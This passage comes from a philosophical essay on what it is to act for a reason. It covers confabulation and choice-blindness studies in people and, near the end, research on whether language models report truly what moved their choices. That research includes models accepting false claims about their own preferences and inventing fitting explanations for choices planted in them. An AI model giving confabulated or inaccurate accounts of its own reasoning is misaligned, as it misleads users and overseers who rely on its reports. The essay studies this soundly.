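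He denies that the exceptions refute the thesis. In his view, an exception is harmless if whatever makes it an exception also makes the action less than fully intentional. The hypnotist gave the woman her purpose. The man touching his hair is hardly paying attention, and would not mind if his fingers stopped or strayed. Raz says something similar about actions that express emotion, which he thinks we control less tightly. This fits smashing dishes in a rage better than it fits acts of affection. A father who rumples his daughter's hair may be paying close attention and controlling his hand carefully.

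Raz cannot treat Jamie this way. Jamie goes to look at a horrible accident outside his window, though he could stay where he is and knows that the sight will make him sick and that he cannot help. He says he sees no good in looking. Raz argues that Jamie does see some good in relieving the urge, and probably gets a pleasure from looking that he doesn't want to admit. This may well be true of many people who stare at accidents. But if we dismiss some counterexamples as not fully intentional, and say that the people in the rest hold beliefs they deny, it becomes hard to see what could count against the thesis.

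A generalisation can have exceptions and still explain things. Birds lay eggs, and a gull that lays none does not refute this, since something about her genes or health will explain why. In the survey, Orsi doubts that we can say the same about rational agents, because there are no natural conditions for being a rational agent as there are for being a gull. Fix (2026), in *Exceptional Exercises of Constitutive Capacities*, tries to meet this kind of difficulty with an account of what capacities are. On this account, we can interpret the guise of the good as a description of our capacity to act, one that allows for the supposed counterexamples and explains why they are odd. This suits the kleptomaniac, but it is less clear how it would apply to the affectionate father, whose behaviour is not odd.

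*Anscombe, joint action, and the guise of the good* (2025) sets out a further problem for Anscombe-inspired accounts of acting together. People seem able to collaborate without agreeing on what is good about what they are doing. Two neighbours might carry a piano downstairs together, one because she wants to play it and the other because he is tired of hearing it through the ceiling. Each of them sees some good in carrying it, so they are not counterexamples to the thesis about individuals, but there may be no good that they see in it as a group.

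### Good or merely attractive

Like defenders of the thesis, Yao thinks there are limits on what people can intelligibly want, but she does not think the limits have to do with goodness. She ties a desire's intelligibility to whether we can praise or resent the person for it. If a man spreads his green books on the roof, as in Anscombe's example, we are more likely to study him, manage him or keep our distance than to praise or resent him. P. F. Strawson called this taking the objective stance.

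Control does not explain this difference. The man with the books works carefully and could stop whenever he liked. Yao contrasts him with an artist who cannot stop working to eat or sleep. The artist has less control over her work, but we readily give her credit for it. It would not help to learn that the man thinks it intrinsically good to have green books on the roof, or that he wholeheartedly endorses his desire. So far Yao's view is close to Boswell's.

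But Yao thinks that an action can make sense even if the agent doesn't see any specific kind of good in it. If we ask a woman why she wants something and she says "Because it's so shiny!" or "Because it's so huge!", we understand her at once, without supposing that she thinks it good for things to be shiny or huge. Such attractions can also be intelligent. Someone who is drawn to charming people can learn to tell real charm from flattery, and her attraction will become more discerning, though she may still wonder whether there is anything good about charm. Yao grants that whatever attracts us might also appear good to us, but she thinks this is a substantial claim that defenders of the guise of the good have not established.

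She calls things that people do not find attractive at all "adesirable", to distinguish them from undesirable things, which are bad. Her examples include endlessly counting blades of grass and rubbing one's face along the northeast sides of buildings. She finds a similar category in Aristotle, who discussed people with "beastly" desires, such as the desire to eat dirt, and thought their condition less grave than vice but more frightening.

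Yao's view gives a simpler explanation of many of the cases that trouble Raz. We understand the father who flees, the man who smashes crockery and Jamie at his window because fear, destruction and gruesome sights move people in familiar ways, and we don't have to credit any of them with a belief that he would deny. Her test is less reliable for deciding whether someone acts for a reason. It depends on whether other people can make sense of him, and Raz allows that there could be a culture whose members act for reasons that we cannot understand at all. Being attracted to something intelligible is also not the same as having a reason. The woman who goes for the shiny thing may be attracted to it without treating its shininess as counting in favour of anything.

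There is a good case that an agent who acts for a reason must see some point in what she does, but a weaker case that she must see something good in it. The shoe painter sees no point in having a heavier left shoe. We would understand him if he said he was playing a game in which the heavier left shoe wins. Boswell would say that the painter now sees some good in the extra weight, because winning is a good. But the game also connects the weight to his other aims, and this may be enough to make sense of the painting, even if he has never asked himself what is good about winning.

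## How a pursuit fits into an agent's wider aims

In *After Virtue* (1981), the moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre imagines waiting for a bus when the young man next to him says the Latin name of the common wild duck. MacIntyre understands the sentence but has no idea what the man is doing by saying it. U.S. Intellectual History Blog's *Alasdair MacIntyre on Narrative, History, and the Unity of a Life* quotes three stories that would explain the remark. The man may have mistaken MacIntyre for someone who asked him about the duck in the library yesterday. He may have just come from seeing a psychotherapist who told him to overcome his shyness by saying anything at all to strangers. Or he may be a Soviet spy giving a badly chosen password to his contact.

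Each of these stories connects the man's words to something else he is trying to do, such as answer a question or meet a contact, and none mentions anything good about ducks. MacIntyre concluded that an action makes sense through its place in a narrative. *Enacted Narratives, Intelligibility and Narrative Embedding* (JAGL, 2020) reprints a passage in which he calls an action "a moment in a possible or actual history".

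But an action's place in a history gives the agent a reason only if the agent is aware of the connection. If a hypnotist had told the young man last week to recite the name at the next bus stop, the instruction would explain his behaviour, but he would have no answer to "Why?", just as Dave had none when he knelt in front of the car.

Some writers think that people impose narratives on events only afterwards. The philosopher of history Louis Mink wrote that stories "are not lived but told". MacIntyre grants that we can call a hope unfulfilled only in retrospect, but replies that people already live with some future in view. The spy knows that he has come to meet someone before anybody tells the story. That knowledge is enough for him to act for a reason, even if his whole life does not form a narrative.

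### Part of something larger

The American philosopher Michael Thompson begins with explanations such as "I'm breaking those eggs because I'm making an omelette." He calls them naive, because they explain one action by another that is already under way. Explanations that cite the agent's wants or intentions, as Davidson's do, he calls sophisticated. Thompson thinks that the naive kind is more fundamental. Speaks (2009), in *Naive and sophisticated action theories*, states the resulting account of intentional action roughly as follows:

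Someone is doing A intentionally if and only if there is something else, B, that she is doing because she is doing A.

Making an omelette can explain why a cook is breaking eggs. Breaking eggs is intentional too, so it must in turn explain something else the cook is doing, such as tapping an egg on the bowl. The same applies to the tapping, and so on without end. Speaks points out that anyone who does one thing intentionally must then be doing infinitely many things intentionally. Thompson accepts this and suggests that it seems unacceptable only if we assume that people must think of each action before they perform it.

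Naive explanations face a problem when a project fails. I fetch a knife because I am making a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, but there is no jelly. Since I am not making the sandwich, my reason for fetching the knife seems to be that I want to make one. It would be odd if my reason depended on what was in the cupboard, so perhaps the want is my reason even when there is jelly. Thompson replies that this argument proves too much. If every knife is dirty, I am not getting a knife either, and by the same reasoning nobody ever has a reason to get a knife, only to try to get one. Speaks asks whether that conclusion is absurd. The dispute matters for theories of what an action is, but both explanations make fetching the knife intelligible by connecting it to the sandwich.

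*Thompson's "Naïve Action Theory"* (2011), a blog post, raises the more troublesome question of why the cook is making an omelette at all. She may be hungry, but being hungry is not a wider action. Thompson does not claim that every action belongs to a wider one, only that every intentional action explains narrower ones. His account therefore shows why it makes sense to break the eggs when making an omelette, but leaves open what sense there is in making the omelette.

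### A step in a plan

Plans connect what a person does now with what she will do later, even when the two are not parts of one continuous activity. They are central to the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of action. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) used the theory to design an artificial agent, but the requirements they set for plans also apply to people.

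Suppose a woman plans to buy a book on her way home from a lecture. She has not decided which route to take or how to pay, and she need not decide yet. But her plan has to meet three demands:

1. **Consistency.** She must be able to carry out all her plans together if her beliefs are true. If she plans to spend all her cash at lunch, she cannot also plan to pay for the book in cash, though she can still plan to buy it with a card.
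2. **Means-end coherence.** She must fill in the details by the time she needs them. If she has not worked out how to reach the shop before it shuts, her plan is in trouble.
3. **Stability.** She should not keep reopening the question of whether to buy the book.

Plans can be more or less stable. Bratman and colleagues imagine a robot that sets out to replace the picture tube in a faulty display, but arrives to find that someone has turned the contrast down. Changing the plan is clearly worthwhile, because turning a knob is much cheaper than fitting a new tube. In another version, the robot finds that it could repair the old tube and works out that this would be slightly better than replacing it, but the improvement is too small to justify the time spent working this out. A designer can prevent such wasted effort by making the robot less ready to reconsider its plans, but it will then miss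 some good opportunities.

Niko Kolodny asks whether demands like these amount to more than "psychic tidiness". In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman (2017) answers that planning is useful, and that coherent plans are also part of governing oneself, at a time and over time. A woman who intends to spend the same money twice has not settled what she will do with it. Bratman's answer gives a planner good reason to care about coherence, but it does not show that any particular plan is worth having.

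### Something the agent can understand herself as doing

People can also make sense of what they do by relating it to their own character. Suppose a woman quarrels with her sister, goes home and scrubs an oven that is already fairly clean. She is not expecting guests, and the scrubbing is not a step in any plan. But she knows that she cleans things when she is angry, so she is not puzzled by what she is doing.

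In *How We Get Along* (2009), which sets out his later theory, Velleman argues that the aim of self-understanding of this kind makes behaviour count as action. In *Meaning* (2015), he compares a rational agent to an improvising actor, who does what would make sense coming from someone with his motives and habits. A stage actor also tries to produce a good story, but an agent need not, so Velleman's agent needs less narrative than MacIntyre's.

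In his contribution to the *Symposium on How We Get Along*, Velleman explains that an agent needs some motive for an action beyond the fact that it would make sense. The woman scrubs because she is angry, and her understanding of herself helps to settle that she scrubs rather than, say, takes up the trombone. On this theory, a reason against doing something is a consideration that makes doing it harder to understand. A man shopping for shoes who remembers that he does not need any may well wonder what he is doing in the shop.

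Philip Clark objects that nobody needs a general aim of doing only what makes sense. Someone looking for her keys aims to find her keys, and it would be odd if she also had a general aim of finding whatever she looks for. Similarly, on each occasion she might aim to do that particular thing only if it makes sense. Clark's objection is compatible with the connection between action and self-understanding, but it makes it less clear that one aim lies behind everything a person does.

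Rees (2014), in *Are intelligible agents square?*, raises a more damaging objection: someone may deliberately act in a way that fits neither her own idea of herself nor anybody else's. For example, a timid clerk might tell his manager exactly what he thinks of him, partly because nobody would expect it. Velleman might reply that the clerk understands this as an act of defiance. That seems right, but then the outburst is intelligible to him because of what he sees in defying his manager, and he can see this even though the outburst is wholly out of character.

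### Saying "went"

Much of what people do intentionally is too small for them to plan or even notice. Raz recalls saying the word "went" while telling somebody about a friend's holiday. He said it intentionally, though he was hardly aware of it.

To explain this, Raz distinguishes two kinds of intention. An independent intention is one a person can have while not doing what she intends. For example, she can intend to finish a paper while she is eating or asleep. An embedded intention is an aspect of how someone acts. It consists in facts such as her continual adjustment of her movements to fit what she believes she is doing. Raz had an independent intention to describe the holiday, but only an embedded intention to say "went". In the same way, a driver who strays a little to the left steers a little to the right without forming a separate intention to do so. Saying "went" makes sense because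 it contributes to the story, and turning the wheel makes sense because it contributes to the drive.

Raz held that idle movements, such as scratching the surface of a table, are intentional but serve no larger activity. He therefore rejected the conclusion, which had tempted him, that some independent intention governs everything we do intentionally.

Not everything a person does in carrying out an aim makes sense as serving it. For example, Ignatius puts a bomb on a passenger plane to destroy some incriminating documents, certain that if the bomb destroys them, everyone on board will die. Raz thinks that Ignatius kills the passengers intentionally. But Ignatius has no independent intention to kill them, and would have been just as happy if the documents had been on an empty, pilotless plane. His embedded intention to kill derives from his intention to destroy the documents. Saying the word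 "went" while telling a story helps to tell it, whereas the deaths do nothing to destroy the documents. So Ignatius's reason for planting the bomb does not give him a reason for killing the passengers.

### The baker and the lake

To see how these connections work together, suppose that in April the baker has four aims:

1. To keep her job, which takes up weekdays from nine to five.
2. To save £50 a week so that she can travel to her brother's wedding in September.
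3. To bake bread for herself and her flatmate on Tuesday and Friday evenings.
4. To visit her father, who lives beside a lake, on Sundays.

After paying her costs and putting aside her savings, she has £12 a week left. She decides to swim across the lake on the last Saturday in August. The lake is a mile wide, and she gets out of breath after ten lengths of the pool.

To get better, she thinks she should swim three times a week by the summer, but the pool charges £5 a visit, and three visits would cost £3 a week more than she has. Taking that from her savings would reduce them by £60 over 20 weeks. So she decides to go to the pool twice a week and, once the water is warm enough in June, to swim in the lake for free after seeing her father.

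She also has to plan the timing. The pool has adult lanes only on Tuesdays and Thursdays, so she moves Tuesday's baking to Wednesday. In April she can leave open whether to hire a wetsuit, but she has to decide before the end of August.

New conflicts may arise. If her brother brings the wedding forward to the last Saturday in August, she cannot keep both plans as they stand. She can still swim in the lake the following week, so she moves the swim.

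Finally, some things would make her give up. A doctor's warning about her shoulder should make her reconsider swimming the lake, but a rainy day should not. Other changes would matter only given her reasons. If she is swimming to raise money for a hospice and all her sponsors would rather pay her to run, she may well run. If she wants to find out whether she can swim a mile, neither running nor a lift in a boat will do, though she would gladly accept the lift if she only wanted to reach the other side.

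These connections make much of her behaviour intelligible. When her flatmate asks why there is no fresh bread on Tuesdays any more, she can explain. If she had announced the swim and changed nothing, we might suspect that she merely liked the thought of it. But we cannot tell from the changes what she sees in swimming across a lake, because they would be much the same whether she was doing it for the hospice, for the challenge or for no reason she could name.

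### Whims

On her way to the post office, the baker notices a ripe blackberry in a hedge and eats it. If someone asks why, she can say that it looked delicious. She had no plan to eat blackberries, and eating this one does not help her post her letter. Yet her action is intelligible, and she seems to do it for a reason. This is also not what Korsgaard calls particularistic willing, since another ripe berry would have done as well.

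She picked the berry on a whim, not as a means to an enjoyable life. We could still credit her with that wider aim, but it is so broad that almost any attraction would fit it. MacIntyre could say that the berry belongs to the history of her walk, but so does everything else that happens on the walk, including involuntary events such as a sneeze.

Bratman's theory allows for a whim like the blackberry. In the design that he and his colleagues proposed, the agent considers means to the ends it already has, but one component also suggests new options when the agent notices a change in its surroundings. The agent can take up such an option if it is compatible with existing plans. On this view, a whim does not have to serve those plans.

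Someone can act for a reason even when the act is incompatible with her wider aims. Suppose the baker sees a beautiful red kite in a shop window and spends £30 of the wedding money on it. She has not changed her mind about the wedding and has no idea how she will make up the £30. We can criticise her planning, but we still understand why she bought the kite.

Thompson's condition is easier for a whim to meet, because it concerns how the parts of an action are related rather than any further aim. The baker leans over the nettles because she is picking the blackberry. This structure seems necessary for any pursuit that takes several steps. It is also very common, and even Radio Man and the man who wants mud meet the condition.

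Still, the more a pursuit displaces, the more explanation we expect. The blackberry takes the baker a few seconds, and "it looked delicious" is enough of an explanation. If she gave up her job to spend the autumn walking from hedge to hedge, that answer would no longer satisfy her father, who would want to know how she had weighed the berries against everything else.

### Indifferent to Tuesdays

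If fitting into wider aims is not necessary for acting for a reason, it might still be sufficient. We can test this by looking for people whose aims fit together well but make no sense to us. The philosopher Sharon Street calls such people "ideally coherent eccentrics".

One of the best-known examples is a man Parfit described in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the usual way, except for those on future Tuesdays, which he doesn't care about at all. He would choose an agonising operation on a Tuesday over a much less painful one on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, because the fact that the agony will be on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it.

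Philosophers often use such characters to argue against the view that a person's reasons depend on her own attitudes. If that view were true, they argue, the man would have good reason to choose the agony, which is absurd. Street defended the view in "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009). According to Bruckner's *Quirky Desires and Well-Being* (2016), Street argues that when we fill in the details of any such case, either the strange desire gives the person reasons after all or we cannot really conceive of the person, so the example does not refute the view.

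Suppose the man begins to care about his pain at midnight, when Tuesday arrives. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) reports Street's observation that his earlier and later selves would then be in conflict. On Monday he might pay a deposit to stop himself cancelling the operation, and on Tuesday he would do all he could to escape. Somebody who lives like this is not coherent over time. If he instead remains indifferent throughout Tuesday, his plans are coherent, but it is less clear that he is in agony if he does not mind it at all.

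In a more difficult version, the man suffers terribly on Tuesday and wishes the pain would stop, but still stands by his choice because he does not think that suffering on a Tuesday counts. He is coherent and his agony is real, but I don't expect many readers to find him rational.

Yet even he has a motivating reason that everyone can understand. He chooses Tuesday because it will spare him pain on Wednesday. He is not drawn to Tuesdays, and would presumably be just as happy to have no operation. It is baffling that the prospect of agony on Tuesday does not move him, and he may be ignoring a strong normative reason. His case is therefore a better test of theories about which reasons people have than of theories about what it is to act for a reason.

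### The man who counts blades of grass

The American political philosopher John Rawls described a more useful case in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A man spends his time counting the blades of grass in park squares and well-trimmed lawns. He is intelligent and earns his living by solving difficult mathematical problems. His aims fit together as well as the baker's do. He works so that he can eat, eats so that he can go on counting, and presumably schedules his other commitments around the counting.

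Bruckner points out that philosophers who cite the grass counter as an example of a worthless life tend to forget why Rawls introduced him. Rawls presented him as an exception to the suggestion that people generally enjoy activities more when these draw on more complex abilities, as chess does compared with draughts. Rawls said that we would first look for other explanations, such as neurosis, but that if it really was the man's nature to enjoy counting grass and nothing else, a plan built around counting would determine what was good for him.

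Rawls's man enjoys counting blades of grass. Another man might keep the same timetable, take the same mathematical work and check the same mowing schedules, but get no pleasure from the counting. It does not interest or soothe him, and he cannot say what he sees in it. He is like a Radio Man who plans his days around his pursuit. His aims are exactly as coherent as those of Rawls's man, and when he solves a mathematical problem, he does it for a reason, namely to earn the money that lets him go on counting. But the coherence of his life does not help us to understand the counting itself.

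So coherence is not enough. A wider aim can make sense of the steps that serve it without itself making sense to anyone, including the person who has it. Adding more steps does not help. If he hired an assistant to sharpen his pencils, we would understand why he hired the assistant, but we still would not understand his interest in the grass.

Bruckner defends the theory that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. Critics object that it cannot be good for anyone to count blades of grass or amass a giant heap of lint. Bruckner replies that satisfying even a quirky desire is good for someone, provided that she could, if asked, give a desirability characterisation that others would understand. The grass counter might say that counting is soothing, like a walk on the beach, or that it has taught him to appreciate how much the blades differ. A man who knocks down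 icicles might say that he loves to hear them crash.

Bruckner holds common desires to the same standard. A woman who wants to watch the sunset usually doesn't need to explain herself, because others can guess what she likes about it. But if she can say only that her parents brought her up to watch it, she has explained where her habit came from, but not what she sees in the sunset. "I like it" is enough when she plainly means that something gives her pleasure, as when she orders chocolate ice cream, but Bruckner thinks it is not enough when she means only that she is drawn to collecting goat hooves.

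People can explain why they pursue something without mentioning a further aim. Bruckner contrasts wanting a hammer to build a house with wanting to walk in the park for pleasure, and denies that the walk is a means to pleasure in the way the hammer is a means to the house. Likewise, the grass counter who finds counting soothing need not be doing it in order to calm down. What he likes about counting is that it soothes him, and he may still want to count for its own sake.

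This condition correctly separates the two grass counters, but it is too demanding as a test of acting for a reason. Bruckner considers a woman who wants to walk on the beach but cannot say what she sees in it or confirm any suggestion others make. He concludes that the walk would not be good for her. That is hard to believe if she comes home happier every time. She may have a dim sense of what draws her there, as Platts's outsider among the bone-gnawers does, but be bad at putting it into words.

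A fluent answer can also be wrong. The man who gets nothing from counting grass might be embarrassed by the question and say he finds it soothing, because that is what people say about walks on the beach. He might even come to believe it. We would then think we understood why he counts, although his answer didn't explain it.

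## Whether the reasons an agent cites are the ones that moved it

The man who gets nothing from counting grass may say that it soothes him and believe it. Psychologists call it confabulation when a person gives a false explanation of his own behaviour without noticing that he has made it up.

His case separates three things that usually go together:

- A feature moves someone if it makes a difference to what she does. The colour of the jar moves the woman if she would have stayed in her chair had it been green.
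- She can cite a feature if she can give it as her answer to "Why?".
- She cites it truly if it is among the features that moved her.

Someone who cites her reasons truly can still leave out mere causes, such as sunlight on the glaze.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

Much of the evidence that people cite the wrong features comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one study, they pretended to be running a consumer survey and asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons. When interviewers asked directly whether position might have mattered, nearly everyone denied it, usually with "a worried glance at the interviewer".

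Nisbett and Wilson also discussed an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. When they were stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging as he walked past. They typically tied a weight to a cord and made a pendulum within 45 seconds. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third said that the swinging cord had given them the idea. Some people had earlier seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint that did not help anyone solve the problem. All of them said that the twirling had helped and that the swinging had not.

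These results do not show how often people are wrong about themselves. Nisbett and Wilson admitted choosing situations for their own studies largely because they expected people to be wrong. The effect of position also varies with the arrangement. In *Preferring the One in the Middle*, Rodway, Schepman and Lambert (2012) found that people shown a line of five pictures favoured the middle one.

A more serious problem is that the shoppers' answers may have been true. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics about the stocking study have mistaken what introspection is supposed to reveal. Suppose a shopper handled each pair in turn, and the last one seemed sheerer to her. When she said she chose it because it was sheerer, she reported her reason correctly, although she was wrong about the stockings and their position had caused her mistake. She is like the baker whose jar turns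 out to hold plaster. But if she just pointed to the last pair and thought of its sheerness only when the interviewer asked, she confabulated. The study cannot distinguish these cases, because she would have chosen the same pair and given the same answer in both. It also cannot show that position moved any particular shopper, since some would have picked the right-most pair anyway.

### Explaining a choice one did not make

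In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to catch individual people giving false explanations. They showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive one. The experimenter then slid a photograph across the table and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the 15 rounds, he used a card trick to give them the photograph they had rejected.

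Participants noticed the swap at once in 46 of 354 swapped rounds, or 13%. Including people who reported noticing later, the total was no more than 26%. People noticed more often when they could take as long as they liked to choose, but not when the two faces were less alike.

Some explanations cannot have been true. A person who had chosen a photograph of a blonde woman, and was then handed one of a dark-haired woman, might say he had chosen her for her dark hair. Other explanations fitted only the original choice. For example, someone handed a photograph of a solemn woman said he had picked her because she smiled. Raters who did not know which photographs had been swapped judged the explanations of swapped choices to be just as confident, detailed and emotional as the others.

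Researchers have since found the same effect, called choice blindness, with other kinds of choice. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, secretly switched the jams and teas that people had just chosen by taste or smell. People noticed no more than a third of the switches. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to compare answers written by AI systems, then sometimes showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. Participants objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps. One participant chose a sensible explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star. When shown the answer she had rejected, which called Lucifer a planet, she praised it as specific and accurate.

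Some participants may have noticed the swap and kept quiet. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the experiment had ruled this out. But *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, by Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, reports evidence from people's pupils and behaviour that some detect the swap covertly. In Wu's study, nine people who had objected to none of the swaps described them afterwards. The true rate of blindness is therefore probably lower than the headline figures. Still, politeness does not easily explain why someone would invent a liking for dark hair.

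The experiment by Johansson and colleagues shows that a fluent, confident answer is poor evidence that the reason someone cites is the one that moved her, because people answer just as well when the reason they cite cannot be the one that moved them. It does not establish that confabulation is the norm even when nobody has swapped anything, a possibility Johansson and colleagues raised. A participant who trusts the experimenter has good grounds for believing that she chose the face in her hand, so she looks at it and works out what she must have liked. People are rarely in this position in ordinary life, and the baker who says she took the jar for the flour may remember why she took it.

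### Huckleberry Finn

People can also be moved by reasons they do not cite. In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* (1884), Huck travels on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that helping Jim means stealing from Jim's owner, and he decides to turn Jim in. But when two men hunting for runaways ask whether the man on the raft is white or black, Huck says he is white. Afterwards he thinks he has done wrong and blames his own weakness.

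The philosopher Nomy Arpaly argues in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003) that Huck acts for a good reason, though he would not recognise it as one. Huck has talked with Jim on the river, heard about his hopes and fears, and come to see him as a person like himself. Arpaly thinks this moves Huck to lie to the men, even though he never concludes that Jim has a right to be free.

Huck may protect Jim out of loyalty or because he feels flattered, and not because of Jim's humanity. Shortly before Huck meets the men, Jim calls him the best friend he has ever had. To decide between these explanations, we would want to know whether Huck would also protect a runaway he had never met, or Jim if Jim had been rude to him. If he would, Arpaly's reading would be more plausible, even if Huck disagreed with it.

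Huck can still explain part of what he is doing. If someone asked why he lied and said that the man was white, he could answer that he wanted to stop the men from taking Jim. But he cannot cite whatever he sees in protecting Jim. Dave, by contrast, had no idea why he was kneeling in front of a car.

Skilled people often respond to features they cannot name. In *Sources of Power* (1998), the psychologist Gary Klein describes a fire lieutenant whose crew was hosing a kitchen fire. When the fire did not die down as he expected, he felt uneasy and ordered everyone out. The floor collapsed soon afterwards, because the main fire was in a basement he did not know about. He attributed his decision to extrasensory perception. Klein's questioning revealed that the room had been too hot and too quiet for a small kitchen fire.

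Maier's experiment suggests some caution, since the lieutenant may just have accepted a plausible story about himself. A single lucky order would not show that heat and quiet had moved him. But if he regularly pulled his crews out of rooms that were too hot and too quiet, and left them in place otherwise, it would be hard to deny that he was responding to these signs of danger.

### Deliberating for a reason

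One might think that a person acts for a reason only when she has deliberated and reached a conclusion about what to do. Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder reject this in "Deliberation and Acting for Reasons" (2012). Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose that nobody does anything for a reason without first deliberating about whether to do it.
2. Deliberating is something people do, and they do it for reasons. For example, the baker stops to think about hiring a wetsuit because it is expensive.
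3. So, before deliberating about the wetsuit, she must have deliberated about whether to deliberate about it.
4. She must also have had a reason for that earlier deliberation, so she must have deliberated about that too, and so on without end.
5. Nobody can complete an endless series of deliberations, so people must do some things for reasons without deliberating first.

A critic could stop the regress by saying that the baker's first piece of deliberation just happens to her and is not something she does for a reason. Some thoughts do come to people this way. But the baker deliberates when a purchase is expensive and not when it is cheap, and she stops once she has learned enough. It would be strange to insist that she hires the wetsuit for a reason but deny that she ever deliberates for one.

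The argument is convincing, but it does not affect the weaker demand that an agent be able to cite her reason if asked. People can have abilities they never use, so this demand does not start a regress. Smithies and Weiss defended their reflective access constraint in a similar way. Huck and the lieutenant are better evidence against the weaker demand, because each seems to respond to something that really counts in favour of what he does, though neither can say what it is.

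A defender could reply that each of them can cite something. Huck wants to keep the men away from Jim, and the lieutenant wants to get his crew out. Requiring only that an agent can cite something is reasonable for people who can talk, and it fits Platts's point that many people only dimly see what draws them to a thing. But it no longer guarantees that the agent knows what she sees in her aim, which Anscombe wanted to find out from the man with the saucer of mud.

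It is also useful in practice for people to know their reasons. If the baker can tell her flatmate why she has moved the baking to Wednesday, he can suggest another solution or point out that she has misread the pool's timetable. If she can't, he has to guess. It is reasonable to expect people who have to live together and answer for what they do to know their reasons. But a consideration may still move someone before she can put it into words. Being able to answer "Why?" also doesn't show that someone has given the right reason, since the people who explained the wrong photograph could all answer it.

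### When answers are cheap

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from vast amounts of human writing, which includes many explanations of why people did things. A model can therefore give a plausible reason for nearly any choice it makes, whatever actually led to that choice.

Wu also tested fifteen language models for something like choice blindness. Each model compared two answers and explained its preference, and Wu then calmly told it that it had preferred the other. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 once dismissed an answer as unhelpful and repetitive, then praised the same answer as focused and clear.

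The nine models could reread their original choices and explanations in the conversation, so their good results do not show that they knew what had moved them. When Wu kept the choice but left out the explanation, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, though six models still corrected him almost every time.

A model can also give a fitting explanation for a choice it had no reason for making. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) studied models playing a game that involved a secret choice. In one condition, the researchers randomly sampled one of the model's possible choices and added it to the conversation. The model's later preference and its explanation each matched that choice about 99% of the time. When the researchers supplied both a choice and a reason for it in advance, the model gave that reason. An explanation that fits a choice may therefore report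 an earlier reason, or the model may have produced it afterwards.

### Reporting hidden weights

To find out whether a model's report is true, researchers need to know independently what moved the model. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices according to weights the researchers picked at random, so they knew what was moving the models' choices.

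They invented 100 characters, each of whom made one type of decision. Macbeth, for example, was buying a flat. The options always differed in five attributes, and the researchers gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and 100. A character's score for an option was

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅,

where each x is how much of an attribute the option has and each w is the weight the character gives it. The character chose the option with the higher score.

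Suppose there are only two attributes, and Macbeth's weights are 80 for quiet and −40 for size. Flat A scores 0.9 for quiet and 0.5 for size, so its total is 72 − 20 = 52. Flat B scores 0.4 for quiet and 0.2 for size, for a total of 32 − 8 = 24, so Macbeth chooses flat A.

The experiment then had three stages:

1. The researchers trained the models on 50 choices by each character. The training examples never mentioned the weights.
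2. They had the models make new choices for each character and used these to estimate the weights the models had actually learned. These correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 would be a perfect match.
3. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The models could not work this out by looking back at their choices, because they could not see them.

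The reported weights correlated with the learned ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Common sense does not explain this, since a character was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. Without the training, the same models' reports hardly correlated with the learned weights (0.10 and −0.01). When the researchers trained the models to report the weights of half the characters correctly, the correlation for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The models also became better at reporting how they made choices for new characters, whose preferences they had not been trained on.

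Plunkett and colleagues note that the best result they know of for people is a correlation of about 0.80. Unlike the stocking study, this result suggests that people can sometimes describe quite accurately what sways their choices.

The models' reports are therefore often roughly true, but it is less clear why. Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspect. Training on Macbeth's choices may have given a model two separate dispositions, one to choose quiet flats for him and another to say that he cares about quiet. If so, the report would be true, but it might stay the same even if whatever produced the choices changed. Similarly, a woman might like quiet flats but know this only because her mother has always told her so.

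### A planted word

A researcher can test whether a model's report depends on the internal state it describes by changing that state and seeing whether the report changes too. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes experiments of this kind, which the AI company Anthropic first published in 2025. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Lindsey recorded a model's activations when it was about to talk about a concept such as bread, then subtracted its average activations for other words. Adding the difference to the model's activations in another conversation inserts the concept there.

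In one experiment, Lindsey showed Claude Opus 4.1, one of Anthropic's models, a sentence and asked what word came to mind. He then wrote the model's answer himself, using an unrelated word such as "bread". When he asked whether the model had meant to say this, it usually said that it was an accident. But if he planted the concept of bread in its activations while it was processing the sentence, it often accepted the word as its own and invented an explanation of why bread had come to mind.

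Lindsey repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words. Planting a different word did not have the same effect, nor did planting the right word after the answer. So when the model judged whether it had meant to say the word, it relied partly on its earlier internal state.

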